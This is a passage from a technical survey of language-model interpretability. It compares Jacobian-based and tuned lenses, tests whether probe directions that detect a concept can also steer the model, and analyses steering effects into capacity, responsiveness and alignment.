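$$W_U^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial q}{\partial h}\right]=W_U^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial p}{\partial h}\right].$$

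Even under these ideal conditions, the tuned lens matches an average derivative of the probabilities, whereas the J-lens averages derivatives of the final activations and then applies the softmax. When the model is almost certain of the next token, small changes barely affect its probabilities, even if they strongly affect its final activations.

Three other differences matter in practice:

- **Later positions.** The J-lens includes effects on later tokens. In a sequence of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions have $t'=t$. (Those pairs still carry a lot of weight, because the skip connection adds an identity matrix to their Jacobians and nothing to the others.)
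- **Unobserved positions.** The tuned lens uses the activation at only one position, so it has the problem of omitted activations described earlier. The Jacobian does not.
- **Non-Gaussian activations.** Real activations often lie on separate plateaus, as described earlier.

A toy example shows how plateaus can make the two lenses give different results. Suppose a unit $m$ is 1 when the model has identified a question as being about Mars, and 0 otherwise. The skip connection carries $m$ to the final layer, where it raises the score for "Mars". Later layers also compute $s(m)$, which raises the score for "red". The function $s$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 but is flat at both ends.

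| | Effect of $m$ on "Mars" | Effect of $m$ on "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Average derivative | 1 | 0 |
| Regression slope | 1 | 1 |
| Changing $m$ from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average derivative isolates what the layer already holds, while the regression includes what later layers will compute from it. An outside reviewer of Gurnee and colleagues' paper gave a similar explanation for the J-lens's advantage, that an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the later nonlinear steps. But here the regression better predicts the effect of a full-sized intervention. If "red" instead came from an earlier position that happened to correlate with $m$, the regression slope could still be 1, but changing $m$ would have no effect on "red". We cannot distinguish these two cases from recordings of $m$ and the output alone.

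### Intermediate steps and final answers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly with prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. For example, the model must identify Mars before it can name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens's top words on this prompt were "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it gave only meaningless fragments below layer 58 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

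They then scored the lenses on six sets of prompts, including two-step facts, misspelled words, arithmetic and rhyming couplets. Each prompt had a known single-token intermediate that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens got credit if the intermediate was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the final score combined many values of $k$. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost none of the intermediates on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

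The order reversed when the lenses were tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, while the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Neither test gives a general ranking, because the first uses intermediates that differ from the output, which disadvantages a lens trained to predict the output. The second measures what the tuned lens was trained to do.

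Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses' vectors and their top words layer by layer:

| Layers | Directions of the lens vectors | Top words |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned have a cosine of about 0.9; the J-lens is nearly orthogonal to both | No two lenses agree |
| 38–58 | The cosine between J-lens and logit lens rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | J-lens and logit lens still mostly differ |
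| 62–92 | | J-lens and logit lens converge; the tuned lens differs |
| Last few | All cosines approach 1 | All agree |

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's predictive advantage came almost entirely from its constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. Without this constant, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens. A lens can therefore predict the next token better than other lenses while barely using the activation.

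The second row also shows why similar directions do not guarantee similar readouts. Suppose two lens vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0.7,0.71)$, with a cosine of about 0.7. If the second unit is uncorrelated with the first and has 100 times its variance, the two vectors' scores correlate at only 0.1 over the data. Belrose and colleagues found a few dimensions with very high variance in language models, so this problem could plausibly arise in practice.

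### Ablations and swaps

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by removing the activation's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate word. On the two-step prompts, removing the J-lens component changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens component. But the components can differ in size, so part of the J-lens's larger effect could come from removing a larger component.

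Their swap test is more specific. Let $V=[v_s\;v_t]$ contain the lens vectors for two words, such as "spider" and "ant". The swap computes the activation's coordinates along them, $c=V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, and exchanges the two:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V(\sigma(c)-c),\qquad \sigma(c_1,c_2)=(c_2,c_1).$$

The swap leaves everything orthogonal to the two vectors unchanged. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new intermediate in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using the other lenses' vectors succeeded substantially less often.

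Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Belrose and colleagues had also tested the tuned lens earlier, using ablations. They searched for perpendicular directions whose mean-ablation most changed the lens's output, then ablated the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Tuned-lens directions therefore have substantial causal effects in the model. However, mean-ablation has larger effects along directions in which activations vary more, and this alone would tend to raise the correlation.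 Unlike the swap test, the ablation test also doesn't check whether the lens's vector for a particular word controls that word's role in a computation.

### How much comes from the choice of target?

The J-lens differs from the tuned lens in both its method and its target. Gurnee and colleagues varied several details of the J-lens, such as whether gradients flow through the attention weights and whether to average over present positions, later positions or both, and they describe the results as fairly consistent. With as few as ten prompts, the J-lens beat both the tuned lens and the logit lens. But the outside reviewer read the results as showing that a J-lens restricted to the present position is only slightly better than the logit lens. On that reading, most of the measured gain came from including later tokens, though Gurnee and colleagues found the restricted version more useful in earlier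 layers.

A second correlational method provides a better-matched comparison. To cover words longer than one token, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages on varied topics, each ending just before a given word $w$ would naturally appear. They recorded the mean activation $\mu_w$ at the last position of these passages and computed

$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

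where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Apart from $\lambda$, this is the discriminant probe $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ from earlier. Its link with the J-lens is again Stein's lemma, which for Gaussian activations makes $t_w$ proportional to the average gradient of the probability that $w$ comes next.

For single-token words, the template lens performed about as well as the J-lens. On one set of two-step prompts it was slightly worse at identifying the intermediate and modestly better at swaps, while on another set it was better at identifying the intermediate and worse at swaps. It was much better for words of several tokens, because the J-lens can represent only fragments of them.

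This is some of the best evidence that correlational and derivative-based analyses can agree in a large language model. It also means that the tuned lens can't be failing simply because it is correlational. The target and the data seem to matter a lot. The template lens averages over passages written to vary everything except the next word, which should weaken many of the accidental correlations in ordinary text. But it still sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

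### Content that one method detects and another does not

Even a good J-lens covers only part of what an activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues took the mean activation for a concept, subtracted the mean for other concepts, and approximated the result by a combination of 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights. This approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's squared length. When they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping this part for another item's put that item in the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector, rescaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

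Some of this difference follows from the definition of J-lens vectors, which are the directions that make the model more likely to output particular words. The two-step prompts are a fairer test because the model never outputs the intermediate result. On these prompts, the J-lens part of a difference-in-means probe changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the rest of the probe changed it in 28%.

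A probe and the J-lens can also respond to different things. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A Python probe with its J-lens part removed barely moved, although real Python code did move such a probe. Past-tense sentences strongly activated a tense probe, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's ranking. The model clearly represented the tense, so a low J-lens score is poor evidence that information is absent.

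A high J-lens score doesn't prove that the model is using the information for its current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed both the language the model named and its answer about a famous author in that language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The J-lens averages over contexts, so it cannot show which of a direction's possible effects will occur in a particular context.

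### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens mostly produces noise. Gurnee and colleagues were unsure whether these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

A later variant, the R-lens, suggests that the original lens is at least partly the cause. The R-lens averages over prompts in the same way, but its backward pass uses the relevance rules described earlier, except the one for attention.

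Pass@10 is the share of intermediates that appear among a lens's top ten tokens. Averaged over layers, it was higher for the R-lens than for the J-lens in every open model tested except the smallest of each architecture. The gain grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On a prompt about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

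A lens that gives better readouts does not necessarily find directions with more causal effect, so the developers also removed each lens's vector for the intermediate answer on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens vector reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens vector. The exceptions were two smaller models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. The sample is small, but the result is some evidence that the early readouts are more than word associations.

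The raw Jacobian is still the correct derivative, but it includes how each normalisation and activation function responds to a tiny change, and these terms multiply through dozens of layers. Holding some of them fixed, as the relevance rules do, estimates the effect of a tiny change less accurately but apparently better summarises what an activation contributes at its full size. In the earlier example of $h^2$, fixing one factor likewise predicted large changes better than the gradient did.

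### Tests by other researchers

An independent test on GPT-2 compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens, fitted on 30 sequences, did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens for GPT-2 small on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token, so this result conflicts with theirs less than it first appears to. The test also didn't look for intermediate results that the model doesn't output, and the logit lens works unusually well in GPT-2. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is more troubling because its average includes later positions. With only two small models, we can't tell whether the cause is size, architecture or the way the experimenter fitted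 the lens.

Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers about twentyfold, from 8,320 to 408. A few unusual positions can therefore distort an average Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from similar exclusions in Sonnet 4.5.

The experimenter also noticed that a lens can get a good ranking score by always suggesting common tokens, because these are often near the top of the model's predictions. With only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries kept, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers, but it gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The tuned lens's constant gives it a similar advantage in early layers.

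The outside reviewer's team had more success with the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, where they reproduced several of the main findings with a J-lens fitted on just 25 prompts. The reviewer found the swaps of unspoken intermediate results especially convincing evidence that models store such results in consistent directions. But the reviewer considers the J-lens a rough approximation to those directions, likely to miss some concepts and to suggest others that are not there. The reviewer therefore thinks it is better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, and that errors in its vectors matter more when researchers use them to intervene.

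### Relations between words

Average Jacobians had already proved useful for a narrower purpose. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to a related object, such as the trumpet. Let $s$ be the activation at the subject's last token and $F(s)$ the final activation from which the model predicts the object. For each relation, they averaged the Jacobian of $F$ over eight examples to get a matrix $W$, and approximated

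$$F(s)\approx\beta Ws+b.$$

A first-order Taylor expansion would have $\beta=1$, but this underestimated how much $F$ changed from one subject to another, so they used a larger value. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rewrite the approximation to show why this matters:

$$F(s)\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big[F(s_i)+\beta J_i(s-s_i)\big],$$

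where the $s_i$ are the example subjects and $J_i$ is the Jacobian at $s_i$. Only the second term depends on the new subject. Suppose the first term puts "guitar" 3 points ahead of "trumpet", and the second term moves "trumpet" up by 2 points for Miles Davis when $\beta=1$. The map then wrongly answers "guitar", but with $\beta=2$ it answers "trumpet". The J-lens doesn't need this correction, because it has no constant term and its normalisation removes any overall scale.

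Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to normalisation layers, though plateaus would have the same effect. Scaling can correct the size of a predicted change but not its direction.

In GPT-J, the scaled map reproduced the model's prediction for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. It failed on others, such as naming companies' chief executives. It was also more faithful than a linear regression fitted on eight examples. This comparison is weak evidence about whether the two maps would agree with more data, because a regression on eight examples can estimate slopes in at most seven directions of GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation space, whereas every Jacobian covers all 4,096 dimensions.

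They also tested the map by inverting it. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final activation $o'$ of a guitarist and computed

$$\Delta s=W^\dagger(o'-o),$$

where $o$ is the original final activation and $W^\dagger$ is a pseudoinverse that ignores the directions with the smallest singular values. They added $\Delta s$ to the subject's activation, ran the rest of the model and checked whether its top answer was now "guitar". According to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), Hernandez and colleagues found a consistent relationship between how faithfully a map reproduced the model's predictions and how well such edits worked. That is encouraging evidence for average Jacobians, because the edits are full-sized interventions on the real network.

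However, a map can score well on faithfulness when a relation has only a few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university they asked about, so a map that always gave that token would match the model's 59% of the time. They also built a readout without using the relation, by averaging Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for". Across 28 relations, faithfulness tended to be higher where this readout ranked the model's answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A relation map's success may therefore depend more on what the subject's activation already makes prominent than on whether the model computes that relation linearly.

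## Does the direction that detects a concept also control it?

Swapping two J-lens vectors changed a model's answer in the way the swapped words implied, so the same direction can sometimes be used both to read an activation and to change it. Researchers often steer with a direction they chose because it detects a concept. This sometimes works, but many directions that detect a concept almost perfectly control it poorly.

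Othello-GPT is one of the clearest cases in which probes that detect a concept can also be used to control it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The model never received a picture of the board. The researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. They then adjusted the activations until the probes predicted a board with one disc flipped, and ran the remaining layers. The model's predicted moves changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could reach.

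These probes were nonlinear, and linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes were trained to label discs as black or white. Linear probes were accurate when they predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. That changes with every move, so a fixed direction for "black" would have to reverse its meaning each turn. With the new labels, adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the nonlinear method had.

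Othello is a favourable case because the legal moves depend only on the board and on whose turn it is, so the later layers need exactly the information that the probe predicts. Most labels for ordinary text are much less closely related to the next word.

### Early evidence of a gap

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) asked whether BERT uses the information that probes can decode. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, removed the classifier's directions from the activations, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing, then measured how much worse BERT had become at filling in missing words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

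A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much harm removing that property would do. Removing information about parts of speech did a lot of harm, whereas removing information about phrase boundaries did almost none, although probes could decode both. Removal also took more than one round, so the first classifier had not found the only direction that carried the property.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded the activations of LLaMA models on simple true and false statements, then fitted a logistic probe and a difference-in-means direction. The two had similar accuracy, but steering with the difference in means had a larger effect on whether the model treated a statement as true. Their explanation is that the part of a probe that cancels overlapping features helps with classification but not with steering. This explanation involves the factor of $\Sigma$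 that separates patterns from filters.

### One benchmark for both tasks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and two in the 9-billion-parameter version. Methods that needed labelled data got 144 examples per concept. The detection test used new texts, some of which contained a related word in a different sense to make the task harder. In the steering test, the model answered general instructions while the researchers added a vector to its activations. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0.

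Difference-in-means directions were among the best detectors, but prompting steered the model better than any change to its activations did, with fine-tuning second. Features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detection or steering.

Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector to both detect and steer a concept. It was competitive at both tasks, so one direction can do both reasonably well, but training for detection alone may not find such a direction.

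The training data may have made the gap larger. GPT-4o-mini generated the examples that contained a concept, while the Gemma model itself generated those that did not. A difference in means could therefore include differences in style unrelated to the concept, and these could interfere with steering.

### Features that respond to inputs and features that change outputs

A sparse autoencoder feature has two vectors. The encoder uses one to compute how active the feature is, and the decoder uses the other to write the feature back into the activations. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, then steer with its decoder vector. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this is the wrong way to choose features for steering.

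They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder vector to get a list of 20 tokens, then compute two scores:

- The **input score** is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list.
- The **output score** comes from an intervention. They strongly increase the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the increase in $(1-r/|V|)\,p$.

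They sampled 100 features from every layer of the two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Increasing it moderately had no relevant effect, and increasing it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its listed tokens were all forms of "hair". Steering with this feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

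Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the listed tokens. That result is partly circular, because the output score also measures whether the feature promotes those tokens. The AxBench ratings are a more independent test. The table gives steering scores for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
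| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered features with the original AxBench scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Filtering discards the concepts whose features fail the test, so the last row covers an easier set of concepts than the others. The result still supports their main point that a quick intervention predicts steering better than the texts that activate a feature.

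*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering. However, features similar to the probe direction tended to steer about equally well, so a probe can still help to find candidates. The dispute about autoencoders continues, with *Steering LLMs?* (2026) arguing that they can outperform the simple baselines after all.

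### The angle between detecting and controlling

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it, for two behaviours in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The first behaviour was wrapping JSON, a data format, in the three backticks that mark a block of code. The model did this whenever it was asked for JSON. The researchers took the unembedding row for an opening brace, subtracted the row for the backticks, and scaled the result to length 1. The activation's component along this direction separated the two formats. Adding 3.5 times the direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the backticks on every query, although it changed the activations by only 0.6% of their length. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

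This agreement follows almost directly from how the direction is defined. Apart from normalisation, the direction is the gradient of the model's preference between the two opening tokens at the final layer. A late activation's component along it is roughly the logit lens's estimate of that preference, so the direction should both predict the choice and change it. A difference-in-means direction fitted to the same two formats was nearly perpendicular to this direction.

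The second behaviour was answering questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones. But the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the difference in means between the two groups made it refuse even less often.

For control, Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction from the unembedding rows of words that tend to open a refusal, minus those of words that open an ordinary answer. They also built a second detection direction from cautious and confident opening words. The cosines were all small:

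| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Detection from opening words, and refusal | 0.12 |
| Detection from difference in means, and refusal | −0.06 |
| The two detection directions | 0.11 |

The value of 0.12 was about six times what chance would give, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. Galeone and colleagues interpret this consistency as a stable feature of language models, but the word lists offer a simpler explanation. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the unembedding rows were otherwise perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

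$$\frac{1/20}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}}\approx0.11.$$

The same lists would produce a similar value in any model.

Compared with no steering, steering with the detection direction rotated 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal on 55 real questions. This comparison doesn't show how much the rotation itself contributed. In a smaller test that compared angles, the unrotated detection direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question out of 20.

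The angle also doesn't predict which behaviours researchers can steer. With detectors fitted to activations, it was close to 90° both for formatting, which was easy to steer, and for invented answers, which were not. Galeone and colleagues propose testing instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The formatting direction detected formatting almost perfectly. The refusal direction scored about 0.7 at distinguishing invented questions from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. This test seems more useful than the angle, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

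### Decodable information that does not help

A network that encodes something clearly may not perform better for it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with grammar in 32 open language models. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence, and scored them by how many words they attached to the right place in the tree. They then tested each model on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one grammatical sentence in each. Probe accuracy did not clearly predict a model's accuracy on BLiMP, either across all grammatical phenomena combined or for each one separately. This comparison between models involved no steering, so it doesn't show that any particular model fails to use the syntax encoded in its activations.

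Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a decodable signal to correct mistakes on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question ten times with written reasoning. Liu called a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten attempts were right, since the model could evidently solve the question. A probe could distinguish these mistakes from other wrong answers. But 29 versions of steering, tested on 1,273 questions, left accuracy essentially unchanged. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

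The probe was much weaker than the detectors in the other studies. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and it detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. Timing may matter more, because Liu recorded activations at the last token of the finished answer, after the mistake had already happened. At the end of the prompt, the probe's accuracy was only 54.4%, where chance was 50%, so the signal may be mostly a consequence of the mistake. Even a perfect error detector wouldn't identify which of the other answers was right, and a fixed steering vector cannot point to a different answer for each question.

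The signal still helped show when not to trust an answer. A related probe for correctness ranked right answers above wrong ones 61% of the time on new questions, more often than five standard measures of uncertainty did.

### Steering where a readout finds nothing

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the reverse case. It uses function vectors. A function vector is the mean activation on prompts with correct examples of a task, minus the mean on prompts with incorrect examples. Adding the vector for "give the plural" to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 such tasks on six models and checked whether the logit lens could find the correct answer at any layer before steering.

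Steering worked but the logit lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in only three. The steering vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the lens found correct answers only in layers 28 to 32. Even vectors that produced more than 90% correct answers gave incoherent lists of words when Nadaf applied the lens to them directly.

This is stronger evidence of the logit lens's limits than of control without detection. The lens tests for the answer, such as "mice", but the vector probably carries the instruction to form a plural, which later layers then apply. The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers. A function vector is a difference in means, so the two kinds of prompt have different average activations along it, and a probe trained to recognise the task might have succeeded.

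### Three factors in a steering effect

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) explain why a direction that represents a concept can fail to promote it. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, $P_c=\sum_i r_ip_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 otherwise.

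Adding a small vector $v$ to the activation changes the logits by about $u=Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. The softmax turns these changes into changes in probability:

$$\Delta p_i\approx p_i\,(u_i-\bar u),\qquad \bar u=\sum_jp_ju_j.$$

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. Adding up the changes over the concept's tokens gives

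$$\Delta P_c\approx\sum_ip_i\,r_i\,(u_i-\bar u)=\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,u).$$

This covariance is taken over the vocabulary on a single input, with each token weighted by its probability, unlike $\Sigma$, which is taken over inputs. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\Delta P_c\approx\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

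**Capacity** measures how strongly the output responds to a step along $v$, regardless of the concept. **Responsiveness** depends only on the current predictions. Since $r$ contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P_c(1-P_c)}$, which is 0.5 when the concept's probability is one half and 0.01 when it is one in 10,000. **Alignment** measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over the others.

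Suppose the next word is "blue" with probability 0.2, "red" with probability 0.3 and "the" with probability 0.5, and the concept is blue. Responsiveness is then 0.4. The last column gives the change in the probability of "blue" per unit of a small step:

| Change in logits of "blue", "red", "the" | Capacity | Alignment | Effect on "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
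| 1, 3, 0 | 1.3 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

All four directions raise the logit of "blue" by the same amount, but the third makes "blue" less likely because it raises the logit of "red" much more.

### Testing the factors

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition with 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They counted a token as expressing a concept if it appeared in texts written to illustrate the concept but never in neutral texts.

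They first asked how many directions have high capacity. If $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, the squared capacity is $v^\top Gv$ with $G=J^\top FJ$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $G$. The effective number of sensitive directions is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which counts directions much as the effective rank does. The median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. It was lowest in early layers. Capacity also predicted the size of finite changes well. For a step of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$, the predicted Kullback–Leibler divergence is $\tfrac12\alpha^2v^\top Gv$, and this closely tracked the measured divergence.

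Concept directions overlapped only modestly with the sensitive directions. Difference-in-means directions had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than linear probes. If Gemma's sensitivity were spread evenly over 25 of its 3,584 dimensions, a direction among those 25 would have about 12 times the capacity of a typical random direction, far more than the 1.9 times measured for difference-in-means directions.

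The evidence on responsiveness is weaker than it looks. As long as the text stayed fluent, 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5% of the model's predictions. But Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the top 2.5% is about 6,400 tokens, which would include most plausible next words. Steering along random directions also gave much the same result.

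To study alignment, Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting each concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, the cosine similarity between them was below 0.2 in most models. In a different context, a direction kept less than 10% of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later layers.

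These figures may exaggerate how much the useful directions change. Shafran and Geva's best direction is proportional to $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}J^\top Fr$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. It maximises alignment, not the effect of a fixed-length step. Multiplying by $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ magnifies directions that barely affect the output, and small differences between contexts could change these directions a lot. The plain gradient, $J^\top Fr$, might vary less.

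They then used each concept's difference-in-means direction to steer on 16,000 passages of web text, and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. When all three were low, the effect was essentially zero.

To first order, such reductions follow from the algebra, since a product is small if one of its factors is small. The experiment mainly shows that the first-order formula remains useful for full-sized steering. A separate test supports this: steering only at the quarter of positions with the largest predicted effect improved the final score over steering at randomly chosen positions in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

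### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

The same analysis can improve a probe. Shafran and Geva averaged $G$ over the training texts for a concept, took its 128 leading eigenvectors, and trained a linear probe that could use only those directions. They call the result a causal probe. It combines correlational and derivative analysis, since the labels determine the probe's weights within a subspace set by the Jacobians.

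Its detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary probe. Its median steering score was higher than the ordinary probe's in every model, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. The researchers chose the best steering strength separately for each method, so the ordinary probes could have made up for low capacity with a larger step. They still did worse, perhaps because a larger step also moves the activation further in directions that don't help.

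In many cases, though, the causal probe only matched the simplest alternative, the difference in means, which needs no Jacobians. The causal probe corrects a weakness of ordinary probes, but there is less evidence that it steers better than the difference in means.

### Explanations for the gap

One explanation is that activations contain information that later layers don't use. Amnesic probing supports this for phrase boundaries. So does one of Galeone and colleagues' ablations, in which removing the component that detected invented names hardly changed the model's prediction for "Norlandia". But this explanation doesn't fit Liu's overthinking signal, because erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Liu found that the signal mostly overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, so later layers may use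 the direction for so many things that steering can't change just one.

The factor of $\Sigma$ explains why a probe can steer worse than a difference in means, as Marks and Tegmark found. Shafran and Geva's capacity measurements also fit this explanation. But the factor can't be the whole explanation. The difference in means contains no inverse covariance, yet it steered poorly in AxBench and backfired on invented names.

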